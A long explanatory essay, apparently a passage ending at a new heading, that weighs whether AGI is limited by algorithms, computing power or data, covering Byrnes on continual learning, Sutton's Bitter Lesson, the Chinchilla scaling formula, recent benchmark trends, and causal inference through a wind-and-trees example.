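An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between its cells. Storing the strength of each in one byte would take 100 terabytes, about 130,000 times the size of the genome. The genome is therefore too small to list these strengths and can only contain rules by which the brain grows and learns, which supports Byrnes's view that the inherited design is compact.

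The figure doesn't limit what a person learns in a lifetime. An adult's knowledge comes from decades of seeing, acting and listening to other people. None of that has to fit in the DNA, so a short learning algorithm may still need a great deal of experience.

It also doesn't show that the algorithm is easy to find. Evolution searched for hundreds of millions of years, with vast numbers of animals alive at any time. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) notes that even ambitious automated searches for learning algorithms explore a space of only about 100 bits, far less than the information in a typical algorithm's source code. Byrnes thinks people may find the answer by insight instead. He compares the problem to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Its proof could turn out to be elegant, but nobody has found one in generations of trying, despite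 a million-dollar prize.

DNA operates in a cell that already contains complicated machinery, so the 775 megabytes leave out some of what a child inherits, though it is unclear how much. A commenter on Byrnes's essay also suggested that parts of the brain's algorithm may come from the developing body and not from the genes.

A more serious problem for Byrnes is that the algorithms behind LLMs are compact too. A few pages are enough to describe a transformer and its training method. The size of the genome shows that a short program can lead to general intelligence, given enough experience, but Byrnes needs other evidence that this program is different from those researchers already have.

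### How much experience people need

People seem to learn from far fewer examples than machines do. Many American states require learner drivers to do about 50 hours of supervised practice, which is 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles, more than 130,000 times as much.

Language gives a similar ratio. A 13-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3, an LLM it released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. That is about 11 trillion words, or 110,000 times the child's total. François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

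Both comparisons exaggerate the difference. Waymo's cars covered most of those miles after they had already learned to drive, and the company needs them to be much safer than a new driver. Llama 3 can answer questions about law and chemistry in several languages, which a 13-year-old can't. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, conceded in an interview with Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*, 2025) that a 15-year-old knows much less than an LLM. But he said the 15-year-old somehow knows it more deeply and wouldn't make the same mistakes.

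The learner driver also has a head start. Sutskever cited a remark by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that people learn to drive in about ten hours, and recalled that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. A 16-year-old has spent roughly 85,000 waking hours seeing and moving around. Waymo's 200 million miles would take about 6.7 million hours at 30 miles per hour. If childhood counts as practice, the ratio of Waymo's driving time to the learner's practice falls from 130,000 to about 80.

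Evolution may explain part of what remains. Sutskever thinks it has helped people a great deal with vision, hearing and movement, which mattered to their ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. On this view, people have better inductive biases than machines, but it took an enormous amount of experience over the course of evolution to produce them.

The genome limits how much this can have helped. It can hold about 775 megabytes, and an hour of high-definition video can take up more than that, so children can't inherit anything like a record of what their ancestors saw. But they could inherit quite detailed knowledge. GraphCast's 36.7 million numbers, at 4 bytes each, take up 147 megabytes, so the genome has room for five such models. If only a tenth of the DNA were available for this, it wouldn't have room for one.

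A useful bias can also be very small. The rule that made a single timed drop of the ball sufficient takes only a few symbols to write down. Sutskever gives emotions as a human example. He had read about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever says emotions are relatively simple, yet may give people a built-in sense of whether they are doing well long before they see the final result.

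Evolution could therefore still explain why people learn efficiently, despite the genome's small size, if it supplied compact biases rather than a large store of facts. But this explanation supports the view that an algorithm is missing, because a learner's biases are part of its learning method. If people owe their efficiency to a few megabytes of good biases, researchers still have to discover what those biases are.

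Sutskever doubts that specialised biases are the whole explanation, because people also learn mathematics and programming well, and their ancestors did neither. He thinks this suggests that people "might have just better machine learning, period". This evidence isn't conclusive, since mathematics may draw on much older abilities to deal with space, quantity and language. Sutskever says he has a view about the principle involved but can't discuss it publicly, so others can't assess it. He also allows that neurons may do more calculation than researchers think, in which case hardware would explain part of the difference.

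### Why imitation might not be enough

Experience changes the connections in a person's brain throughout life, but an LLM's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed once training ends. After that, the model can use new information only if it is in the context window, the limited text the model can take into account at one time. Researchers call the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills during use "continual learning".

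LLMs get much of their ability by imitation, since predicting the next word of human text amounts to imitating the people who wrote it. Byrnes argues that a system can't acquire continual learning this way. He imagines training a transformer to predict the moves of a deep Q network as the network learns the Atari game Breakout from scratch. The network improves by trial and error, changing its weights over a million rounds of practice. After training, the transformer's weights are frozen.

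Byrnes asks whether the frozen transformer could now take over and keep improving as the deep Q network would. He thinks it couldn't, because it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to another network's weights while its own stayed the same. Solomonoff's predictor could do it, because the deep Q network's learning procedure is one of the programs it considers, but a transformer can represent only what its fixed series of layers can calculate. According to Byrnes, the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run those steps.

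Byrnes makes the same point with linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. Suppose a company trains an LLM on text from which it has removed every trace of the subject, then puts several linear algebra textbooks in the context window. He predicts that the LLM couldn't solve hard problems that aren't in the books or develop the subject further. Eigenvectors make no sense to someone who doesn't understand matrix multiplication, which makes no sense to someone who has never heard of a matrix. A person spends weeks learning each idea before moving on to the next, but the LLM has to work through the whole chain within its limited number of layers, and do so again for every word it writes.

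One commenter replied that an LLM can write notes. It could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to how it processes text, and start from that explanation when it reaches eigenvectors. Training could reward it for writing notes that help it later. Byrnes answered that the notes would only make the textbook longer, and that the frozen model would still have to understand all of it from the beginning each time. The commenter thought it was too early to rule out that some string of text could work, even if the process was messy and inefficient.

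Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. Byrnes instead cites indirect evidence, such as the billions of dollars a year that companies spend on training data and the apparent agreement among mathematicians that LLMs hadn't come up with useful new concepts. AI has advanced quickly in mathematics since he wrote, so the second observation may not last.

Some researchers have tried to train networks to imitate a learning process. One commenter cited a paper in which a frozen network seemed to do better than the learner it had imitated. Byrnes replied that the network had probably also been trained on later rounds, in which the learner had already found good strategies, and the commenter agreed that he had misread the graph. Byrnes suggests a better test, in which the training data stops while the learner is still improving and researchers check whether the frozen network then beats the best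 score in that data. A clear success would be strong evidence against his view.

Even if Byrnes is right, the problem may be transformers and not imitation. Another commenter pointed out that a transformer can carry out only about as many steps of learning in one pass as it has layers, however it was trained. A different design might not have this limit. Companies could also write a program that collects new data and regularly retrains the LLM on it. Byrnes agrees that this might work, but says the continual learning would then come from the program and not from imitation. He also says his article doesn't show that LLMs can't reach superintelligence.

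*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that no frontier model had yet learned continually by changing its weights, though researchers had begun to explore ways to make this possible. One example is Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI published in February 2026. It uses a second network to turn a document directly into a small set of extra weights for an LLM. Byrnes doesn't count this as the open-ended learning he has in mind.

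People in the industry are more optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that continual learning may be "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *Prosaic Continual Learning* expects better notes and memory to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without any new method, though it reports that one model, Kimi K2.5, kept bringing up an old note about apples when it wasn't relevant. Better memory wouldn't settle the dispute, because Byrnes's claim is about forming new concepts, not remembering facts.

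### Training on checkable answers

Companies no longer train LLMs by imitation alone. They also give them tasks that a computer can mark, such as programming problems with tests, and strengthen whatever led to a correct result. The models can then discover solutions that nobody showed them. But someone has to choose the tasks and build a way to check the answers.

Companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this work is a sign that something is missing. The training would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job as people do, and if they can't, he says, AGI isn't close.

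Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work included judging from slides whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thinks this reply misses why people are useful. Her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, the next task will be different, and nobody wants to build a training programme for each task. He argues similarly that because people can learn to operate existing robots by remote control with very little practice, the main obstacle in robotics must be the algorithm, not the hardware or data.

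Patel's dilemma is overstated, because even a system that could learn on the job might be cheaper to train once on common tools than separately for every customer. Patel accepts this for browsers, but not for the many skills that are specific to one company. A commenter under his essay raised an objection that is harder to answer. Even if an LLM needs 1,000 times as much data as a person, tens of thousands of copies could collect it at once and share what they learned. Together, they might learn a skill faster than a person. The commenter admitted that this wouldn't work for everything. For example, 1,000 copies couldn't be sent to fight 1,000 different wars.

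Sutskever compares today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, because the first student's success is weaker evidence of how he will cope with anything else. Sutskever suspects that companies make models' test scores an even poorer guide to their other abilities by choosing training tasks that resemble the tests on which they want good scores.

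Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could expect better results from more data and larger computers. He thinks another hundredfold increase would make a difference but wouldn't transform what the models can do, so the field is back in an age of research, "just with big computers". He points out that researchers developed the transformer on no more than 64 of the chips available in 2017, so testing a new idea may not require the largest data centre. He has an interest in this being true, since his company has raised $3 billion for research, much less than its largest competitors.

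### Has machine learning already found it?

A much better algorithm would probably have earlier, weaker versions. If so, researchers should see it coming, and might already be using part of it. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in lucrative fields, though he mentions exceptions such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. Patel expects continual learning to arrive gradually, with human-level performance perhaps five to ten years after the first useful versions.

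Byrnes replies that the early versions might not impress anyone. An LLM gets a great deal of human knowledge from text, while a system that learns from scratch has to work everything out, as AlphaZero did. Until it was nearly as capable as a person, it would look worse than an LLM. He thinks it could then improve very quickly, just as AlphaZero needed little extra work to go from good human play to far better. This could explain why nobody has noticed a weak version, but it also means that the absence of one can't count as evidence for his view.

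Some critics think researchers already know much of what the cortex does. One commenter quoted the AI researcher and neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who wrote that machine learning had "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Real neurons can't carry out the standard training method for neural networks in its usual form, so a familiar algorithm might be hard to recognize in a brain. If so, the conflict between theories of the cortex would be weak evidence that its algorithm is unknown.

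Another commenter, who had modelled a deeper part of the brain called the basal ganglia, suggested that the cortex builds a predictive model of the world much as a transformer does. If so, LLMs would differ from the brain mainly in having nothing like the older structures beneath the cortex, and AGI might be an LLM with some additions. This may fit Millidge's more recent view, quoted by Patel, that the amount of expert-written training material companies need is a sign that their models "still lack the critical core of learning".

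Attempts to replace the transformer provide the most direct evidence that new algorithms add little. Researchers have built alternatives, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, which process text differently. A commenter argued that because these match the transformer without beating it by much, they must share a bottleneck, and that most improvement comes from scale.

But these systems all learn to predict text, mostly by the same training method. Another commenter replied that the bottleneck could lie in that whole approach. The comparison shows that changing a network's internal design often makes little difference, but it doesn't show the same for changing how the network learns. The design has sometimes mattered too. Byrnes points to a 2020 study of language models in which transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, followed different performance curves as they grew, so the same increase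 in computing power didn't make them perform equally well.

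## The view that computing power does most of the work

The roboticist Hans Moravec expected researchers to find good algorithms once they had fast enough computers. In the early 1970s, he tried to make a computer see in three dimensions, but his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to do it in real time. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theory was missing. McCarthy joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins, as Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

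### Abilities that follow the hardware

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, measured computer speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). He concluded from thirty years of computer vision that a program can follow a white line at roughly 1 MIPS, track a complicated grey patch at 10 MIPS, and follow a road at 100 MIPS. He estimated from a comparison with the retina that matching a whole human brain would take 100 million MIPS, and he expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030.

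Moravec used the same scale to explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS because laboratories had bought cheaper machines for more researchers instead of buying faster machines. After 1990, the speed available to each program doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs began to recognise speech and drive across the country. Chess programs had improved all along because computer companies lent their best machines to chess projects for the publicity. Moravec credited the progress in chess to "a handful of good ideas" and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the programs could explore.

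Faster hardware also changed which algorithms worked best. At 1 MIPS, the best programs were carefully written by hand. At 100 MIPS, a program could have so many adjustable settings that a learning procedure set them better than a programmer could. In the late 1980s, programs for reading print relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters, but on faster machines they learned new typefaces from examples.

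In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) objected that Moravec's examples were a biased sample. He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they expected speed to be the limit there. They chose problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, and Moravec had given no reason to think that faster machines would solve those. Moravec replied that these researchers had copied only the conscious surface of thought, and that the unconscious part needs both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Moravec thereby conceded some of Hanson's point, because faster chips don't supply that knowledge.

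When Hanson pressed him, Moravec called computing power "the pacing factor for AI" in the circumstances of the time, but accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received far more of it. In a simple model he worked through, 1,000 researchers on ordinary machines would have computers fast enough for human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with supercomputers, on the same total budget, would have them in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error. So even Moravec thought that someone had to search for the algorithms and that fast computers made the search possible.

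### The Bitter Lesson

The computer scientist Rich Sutton drew a broader conclusion from the history of AI. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that general methods able to exploit more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject:

- **Chess.** In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Many researchers had tried to build in a human understanding of the game, and they complained that people don't play by brute force.
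- **Go.** Researchers spent years using human knowledge to avoid search. About 20 years after Deep Blue, programs succeeded by combining large-scale search with learning from games against themselves.
- **Speech.** In a competition sponsored by the American defence research agency DARPA in the 1970s, some systems used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Statistical methods that did far more calculation beat them.
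- **Vision.** Early programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes. Neural networks with only a few built-in assumptions now perform much better.

Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation. The price hardly changes during a single research project, so adding human knowledge is the quickest way to improve a program. Much more computation becomes available over a slightly longer period, but the added knowledge often makes the program harder to scale up.

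The essay can also support the view that an algorithm is missing. Sutton recommends search and learning because they can make use of a faster computer, and he doesn't claim that every program can. He also wants researchers to build "meta-methods" that discover the world's structure for themselves, and inventing such a method is algorithmic research. The vision methods he cites still use some human ideas, such as convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in an image.

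Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI*tl* are meta-methods too, but each extra bit of program length doubles the computation AIXI*tl* needs. A useful method has to improve much faster than AIXI*tl* does as computation grows. Someone who thinks computing power is the main obstacle must therefore believe that researchers already have such a method.

### The scaling hypothesis

In *The scaling hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that neural networks become more general as they are trained with more data and computation, and show new abilities at a scale that is still small by the standards of the world economy. Branwen was responding to GPT-3, which could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Branwen thought this hypothesis explained why abilities that seemed to need complicated designs were appearing in simple networks that had only become very large.

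The argument depends on varied data. Suppose a story mentions an ice cube left on a hot radiator, and the next sentence begins, "When she came back, she found a small". A network could predict "puddle" by memorising similar sentences, but it would have to memorise more phrases for snow on a car bonnet, butter in a pan or a candle in the sun. A rough model of how heat melts things covers all these cases. The internet contains a vast number of such problems, and the best way to predict them all is to model the processes behind the text. A larger network has room for more of these models, and more data makes shortcuts less reliable.

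*larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay by a sceptic, accepts that a system able to predict text perfectly would have to understand a great deal. But this is a claim about the limit, and it doesn't show how close a system of affordable size will come. Enthusiasts responded that GPT-3 was clearly more capable than GPT-2. A single improvement was weak evidence in 2020, but the evidence is stronger now that GPT-4 has also proved a clear improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much computation to learn to predict text as the one before.

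### The Chinchilla formula

A scaling law is an equation that relates a model's performance to its size, its data or the computation spent on it. For large language models, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes this relationship as often regular enough to deserve the name "law". The best-known example comes from DeepMind's work on an LLM called Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the results of their training runs:

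*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

- *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average over all tokens.
- *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.
- *D* is the number of tokens in the training text.
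- *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every word.
- *A* and α determine how much loss comes from the network's limited size, and how quickly this shrinks as the network grows.
- *B* and β do the same for the limited amount of text.

The fit covered more than 400 models, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and gave *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, α = 0.34, *B* = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its terms are:

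- size: 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 = 406.4 / 4,868 ≈ 0.083
- data: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 410.7 / 2,517 ≈ 0.163
- total: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%. If the loss fell to *E*, that probability would be 18%.

These terms shrink slowly. Halving the size term takes about 7.7 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or *C* ≈ 6*ND* in total, so halving both terms takes about 90 times as much computation.

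The same amount of computation can also produce better or worse results, depending on how it is divided between parameters and text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens of text. It used about as much computation as Chinchilla, yet the formula gives it a higher loss, 1.99. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds the best balance by substituting *D* = *C*/(6*N*) into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to *N* to zero. The best *N* then grows in proportion to *C*^(β/(α+β)), and the best *D* to *C*^(α/(α+β)). With the constants above, a company with ten times as much computation should use 2.8 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much text.

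Computing power therefore isn't enough on its own. If the text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large network has a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.163, or about 1.85. The formula has no separate term for computation, which lowers the loss by making it possible to train a bigger network or to train on more text, if that text is available.

The share of the remaining loss that comes from a shortage of text is less certain. *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed data from a chart in the original paper and found that the published constants fitted the data poorly. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different collection of text. The table gives the formula's terms for a model of Chinchilla's size under each set of constants.

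| Fit | *E* | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.87 | 0.078 | 0.077 | 2.02 |

The first two rows describe the same experiments and nearly agree on the total, but the data term in the second row is less than half that in the first. The formula can also mislead when researchers extrapolate it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in computation grew between the models used to fit it and the models whose losses it predicted.

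### Where the algorithm is hidden

The formula has no term for the learning algorithm, because the algorithm affects all five constants. A better learner might have a smaller *B* or a larger β. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) refitted the formula for models that gradually restore hidden words in a text instead of writing it from left to right. The exponents were similar, but for a given amount of computation, these models did best with 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as left-to-right models and a correspondingly smaller network.

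Someone who favours computing power can point to the similar exponents as a sign that the choice of method matters little. But both methods predict text with neural networks, and a person seems to learn very differently. The 100 million words that a 13-year-old has heard are about 130 million tokens. For that much text, both the original constants and those of Besiroglu and colleagues give a data term of about 2.2, at least 13 times Chinchilla's, however large the network. This applies the formula far outside the range of ordinary training runs, and children also learn by seeing and touching things, but the comparison still suggests that a learner with very different constants is possible.

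### Lower loss and better models

A model's loss can fall without progress towards general world-modelling, because the loss is an average in which common, easy tokens count far more than rare, difficult ones. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on working out what a machine will do. If a model raises its probability for those tokens from 1% to 90%, its loss falls by only 0.00045. If it instead raises its probability from 50% to 51% for a tenth of all tokens, perhaps by learning where commas go, its loss falls by about 0.002, more than four times as much.

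Branwen himself has complained that nobody can tell from the smooth loss curve when a model will gain a particular ability, such as breaking into computers. In a comment on *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, he suggests that the curve is the average of hundreds or thousands of separate abilities, each of which improves in sudden steps.

The loss also measures only how well a model predicts data like its training data. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives the example of electricity and magnetism, which physicists of the mid-19th century described with a patchwork of laws. James Clerk Maxwell replaced these with four equations, which implied that electromagnetic waves could travel through space, and this eventually led to radio. According to Asimov Press, a system trained on the measurements of the time might have predicted them perfectly but would never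 have found radio. "Never" may be too strong, because a system that could predict every possible electrical experiment could also predict what a transmitter would do, if someone asked. But a low loss on existing measurements doesn't show that a system can predict every possible experiment.

### Reinforcement learning and time to think

Companies now also use computation to train models on checkable answers, which researchers call reinforcement learning, and to let a finished model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall* quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown on the second use. He said that in his work on poker, letting a program think for 20 seconds about a hand improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer.

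In October 2025, Ord compared the effects of adding computation at answer time and adding it to reinforcement learning, using charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times as much computation at answer time raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so Ord estimated that going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase. He also estimated that a 100-fold increase in computation for learning to predict text, about one GPT generation, has roughly the same effect as a 1,000-fold increase at answer time or a million-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

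Ord thinks reinforcement learning is so inefficient because it provides little information. A model that predicts text can learn from every token, while a model that solves a long problem may learn only whether its final answer was right. Expanding reinforcement learning was still cheap at first, because companies had spent so little on it. If it costs 1% as much as the original training, increasing that spending tenfold adds only about 9% to the total. Once the two costs are equal, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that the two were already equal for its model Grok 4. Answer-time computation has a different drawback, since the company must pay for it with every question.

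These estimates are rough, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its main charts and a better training method could change the ratios. The distinction is still useful for world-modelling. Reasoning at length lets a system get more out of the model it has, and helps it get around the limit on how many steps a transformer can carry out at once. But it can't supply missing facts, such as the strength of the Moon's gravity.

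### Recent progress

Scores on the Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests to measure general ability, have not leveled off as they should have if scaling were running out. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a rise of 17 points in the 13 months after GPT-5.

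METR, which evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though METR later corrected an error that had inflated recent figures by up to about a fifth. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its test has too few tasks of that length. Most of the tasks are also in software, so a long time horizon doesn't show that a model can cope with a hospital ward or a sailing boat.

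Test results don't always match usefulness either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, thought the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had the intelligence but was less useful in many ways, and continued to work mostly with another model.

Both measures are good evidence that progress continued into 2026, but they can't show how much of it came from computing power, because companies were also changing their methods and data. The faster growth began the year OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model. That fits either reading of Sutton's essay, because o1 was both a new method and a new way to use more computation.

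### If scaling stalls

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working, though LeCun has said that scaling LLMs won't be enough for human-level AI. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even if LeCun is right, this might not much change when AGI arrives.

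Alexander first estimates how long the next big idea might take to arrive. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. In a common version, if *t* years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance that the next is more than *x* years away is *t*/(*t* + *x*). Transformers appeared nine years ago, which gives an even chance of something equally important within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, there is an even chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five.

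The result depends heavily on the choice of breakthrough. Alexander's list includes the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, an early neural network. If AGI needs an idea as basic as that, the same rule gives a 50% chance within 59 years and a 25% chance within about 20.

Alexander also argues that companies have little reason to risk money on something else while LLMs keep improving with scale. If the improvement stopped, they would all try the alternatives that researchers had already proposed. He expects "a few months of confusion", after which scaling would continue with the new method from where it had left off. The data centres would already exist, so the new method wouldn't need the years of growth that separated the first transformer from ChatGPT.

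Moravec had described something similar in the chip industry. In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers warned that they couldn't make components much smaller than three micrometres. Solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, and companies spent heavily to develop them once the need became urgent. This is a good precedent for Alexander, but his argument assumes that AI companies also have workable ideas to choose from, as the chip companies did. If Byrnes is right that nobody has found the brain's learning algorithm, AI companies may have nothing suitable to try. If the main shortage is of observations, a new algorithm may not be enough.

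Companies may also already be searching harder than Alexander supposes. A commenter on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, expected them to be working on every available approach because they are racing for AGI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he would bet that there is an undiscovered architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, takes this as a sign that insiders are losing faith in pure scaling. Alexander would also expect Altman's remark from companies that plan to keep scaling with whatever works best.

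Bennett accepts that better hardware made the recent growth of language models possible, but thinks the bottleneck has since moved to sample and energy efficiency. He calls the strategy of adding more computation, data and parameters "scale-maxing". He grants that it will eventually work, but stresses the word "eventually". Each further gain takes more energy, and the method is weakest with anything new, because there are few examples to learn from. If two people learn to mend a table from the same three demonstrations, Bennett argues that the more efficient learner will also be able to mend something the other can't, such as a chair.

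Bennett's claim in 2025 that models like GPT-4 would always struggle with novelty looks too strong, because later LLMs have done much better on the ARC puzzles, which are designed to be unfamiliar. But inefficient learning would be a serious handicap at work. Another of Alexander's readers imagined an assistant that learns 100 times more slowly than a person. Someone would have to demonstrate each task 500 to 1,000 times, and correct a mistake 200 times before the assistant stopped making it. A faster computer would shorten the training after each demonstration, but wouldn't reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

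## The view that observations and experiments are missing

Even a perfect algorithm on an unlimited computer could not determine what its data leave open, as in the example of the falling ball and the Moon's gravity. Some researchers think the available data leave much of reality open, often because nobody has recorded the relevant facts, and sometimes because no amount of observation would show what causes what.

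### Constantin's two essays

In *Why I Am Not an AI Doomer* (April 2023), the writer Sarah Constantin doubted that machine learning was on course to produce adequate world models, reasoning about causes, or goals that survive a change of concepts. Keeping heat in a boiler is an example of such a goal. Engineers around 1800 thought of heat as a fluid, and when physicists later replaced the fluid with the motion of particles, engineers went on insulating boilers for the same purpose. A machine whose goal was defined in terms of the fluid might have been left without a usable goal.

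Constantin also gave the example of a chess engine trained on one format for representing the board, which generally can't apply what it learned to another format. AlphaZero can't use a photograph of a chess position, because its network only accepts a fixed arrangement of numbers. One reader replied that the engine could easily be connected to a second network that reads photographs. Another objected that this makes two systems joined by a programmer's code, and the programmer already knew that both formats describe the same game. That objection seems right, since a general modeller should handle new formats without anyone redesigning it. But the first reader also gave a better example, which was that some networks can translate between two languages even though their training data contained no direct translations between them. Those networks must have learned some of the languages' shared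 content on their own.

Constantin later withdrew her general doubt. In *Rethinking AI*, she expects that the industry will sooner or later create minds "fully intelligent in every sense that we are". Much of her change of mind was about people and money. She had assumed that nobody would pay to develop robots trained by machine learning, but investors then put $675 million into one such company, Figure AI.

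She still thinks that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it. In her view, papers, manuals and diagrams don't contain enough information for an AI to invent things that work on the first try. She is willing to bet that no version of AlphaFold will replace laboratory experiments in biotechnology. Specifically, she believes that every drug that enters clinical trials will have been tested *in vitro*, in a dish or a test tube, before it is tested on animals.

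She could win this bet and still be wrong about the larger point, because even a company with a nearly perfect model would probably run a cheap laboratory test before giving a new drug to animals. A better measure would be how many compounds chemists have to make for each one that works.

### Wind and trees

A small child may think that trees make the wind by waving their branches. Suppose the child notes once a day, for 1,000 days, whether the wind is blowing and whether the trees are swaying, with these results:

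| | Trees swaying | Trees still |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | 450 days | 50 days |
| No wind | 50 days | 450 days |

Wind and swaying each occur on half of the days. On 90% of days, either both occur or neither does. One explanation is that wind moves trees. The wind blows on a random half of the days, and the trees sway on 90% of windy days and 10% of calm ones. The child's explanation is that the trees sway on a random half of the days, and that there is wind on 90% of the days when they sway and 10% of the days when they don't. Both explanations predict the numbers in the table. Data from a million more days would only make those numbers more precise. A preference for simplicity doesn't help choose between them either, because swapping "wind" and "trees" turns one explanation into the other.

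An intervention can distinguish the two hypotheses, which even a million days of watching could not. Suppose someone shakes the trees by hand on randomly chosen days. If wind moves trees, the shaking has no effect on the wind, so the chance of wind is still 50%. If trees make wind, the chance is 90%. Wind on five out of ten such days would be about 165 times as likely if wind moves trees as if trees make wind.

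A third possibility is that a hidden factor drives both the wind and the swaying. If each follows the hidden factor about 94.7% of the time, they agree with each other on 90% of days, and the table looks the same. Shaking the trees can't distinguish this from wind moving the trees. That takes another experiment, such as switching on a giant fan.

| Explanation | Chance of wind when someone shakes the trees | Chance of swaying when someone runs the fan |
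|---|---|---|
| Wind moves trees | 50% | 90% |
| Trees make wind | 90% | 50% |
| A hidden factor drives both | 50% | 50% |

Watching is sometimes enough to tell cause from effect. A film might show that the wind always rises shortly before the trees move, though timing can mislead, since a barometer falls before a storm without causing it. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a change of surroundings can also help. Suppose the child moves to a coast where there is wind on 80% of days, and knows that nothing else has changed. If wind moves trees, they will now sway on 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of days. If trees make wind, they will still sway on 50%. The child can then settle the question by watching the trees, but only if the child knows what is different about the coast.

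### Seeing, doing and imagining

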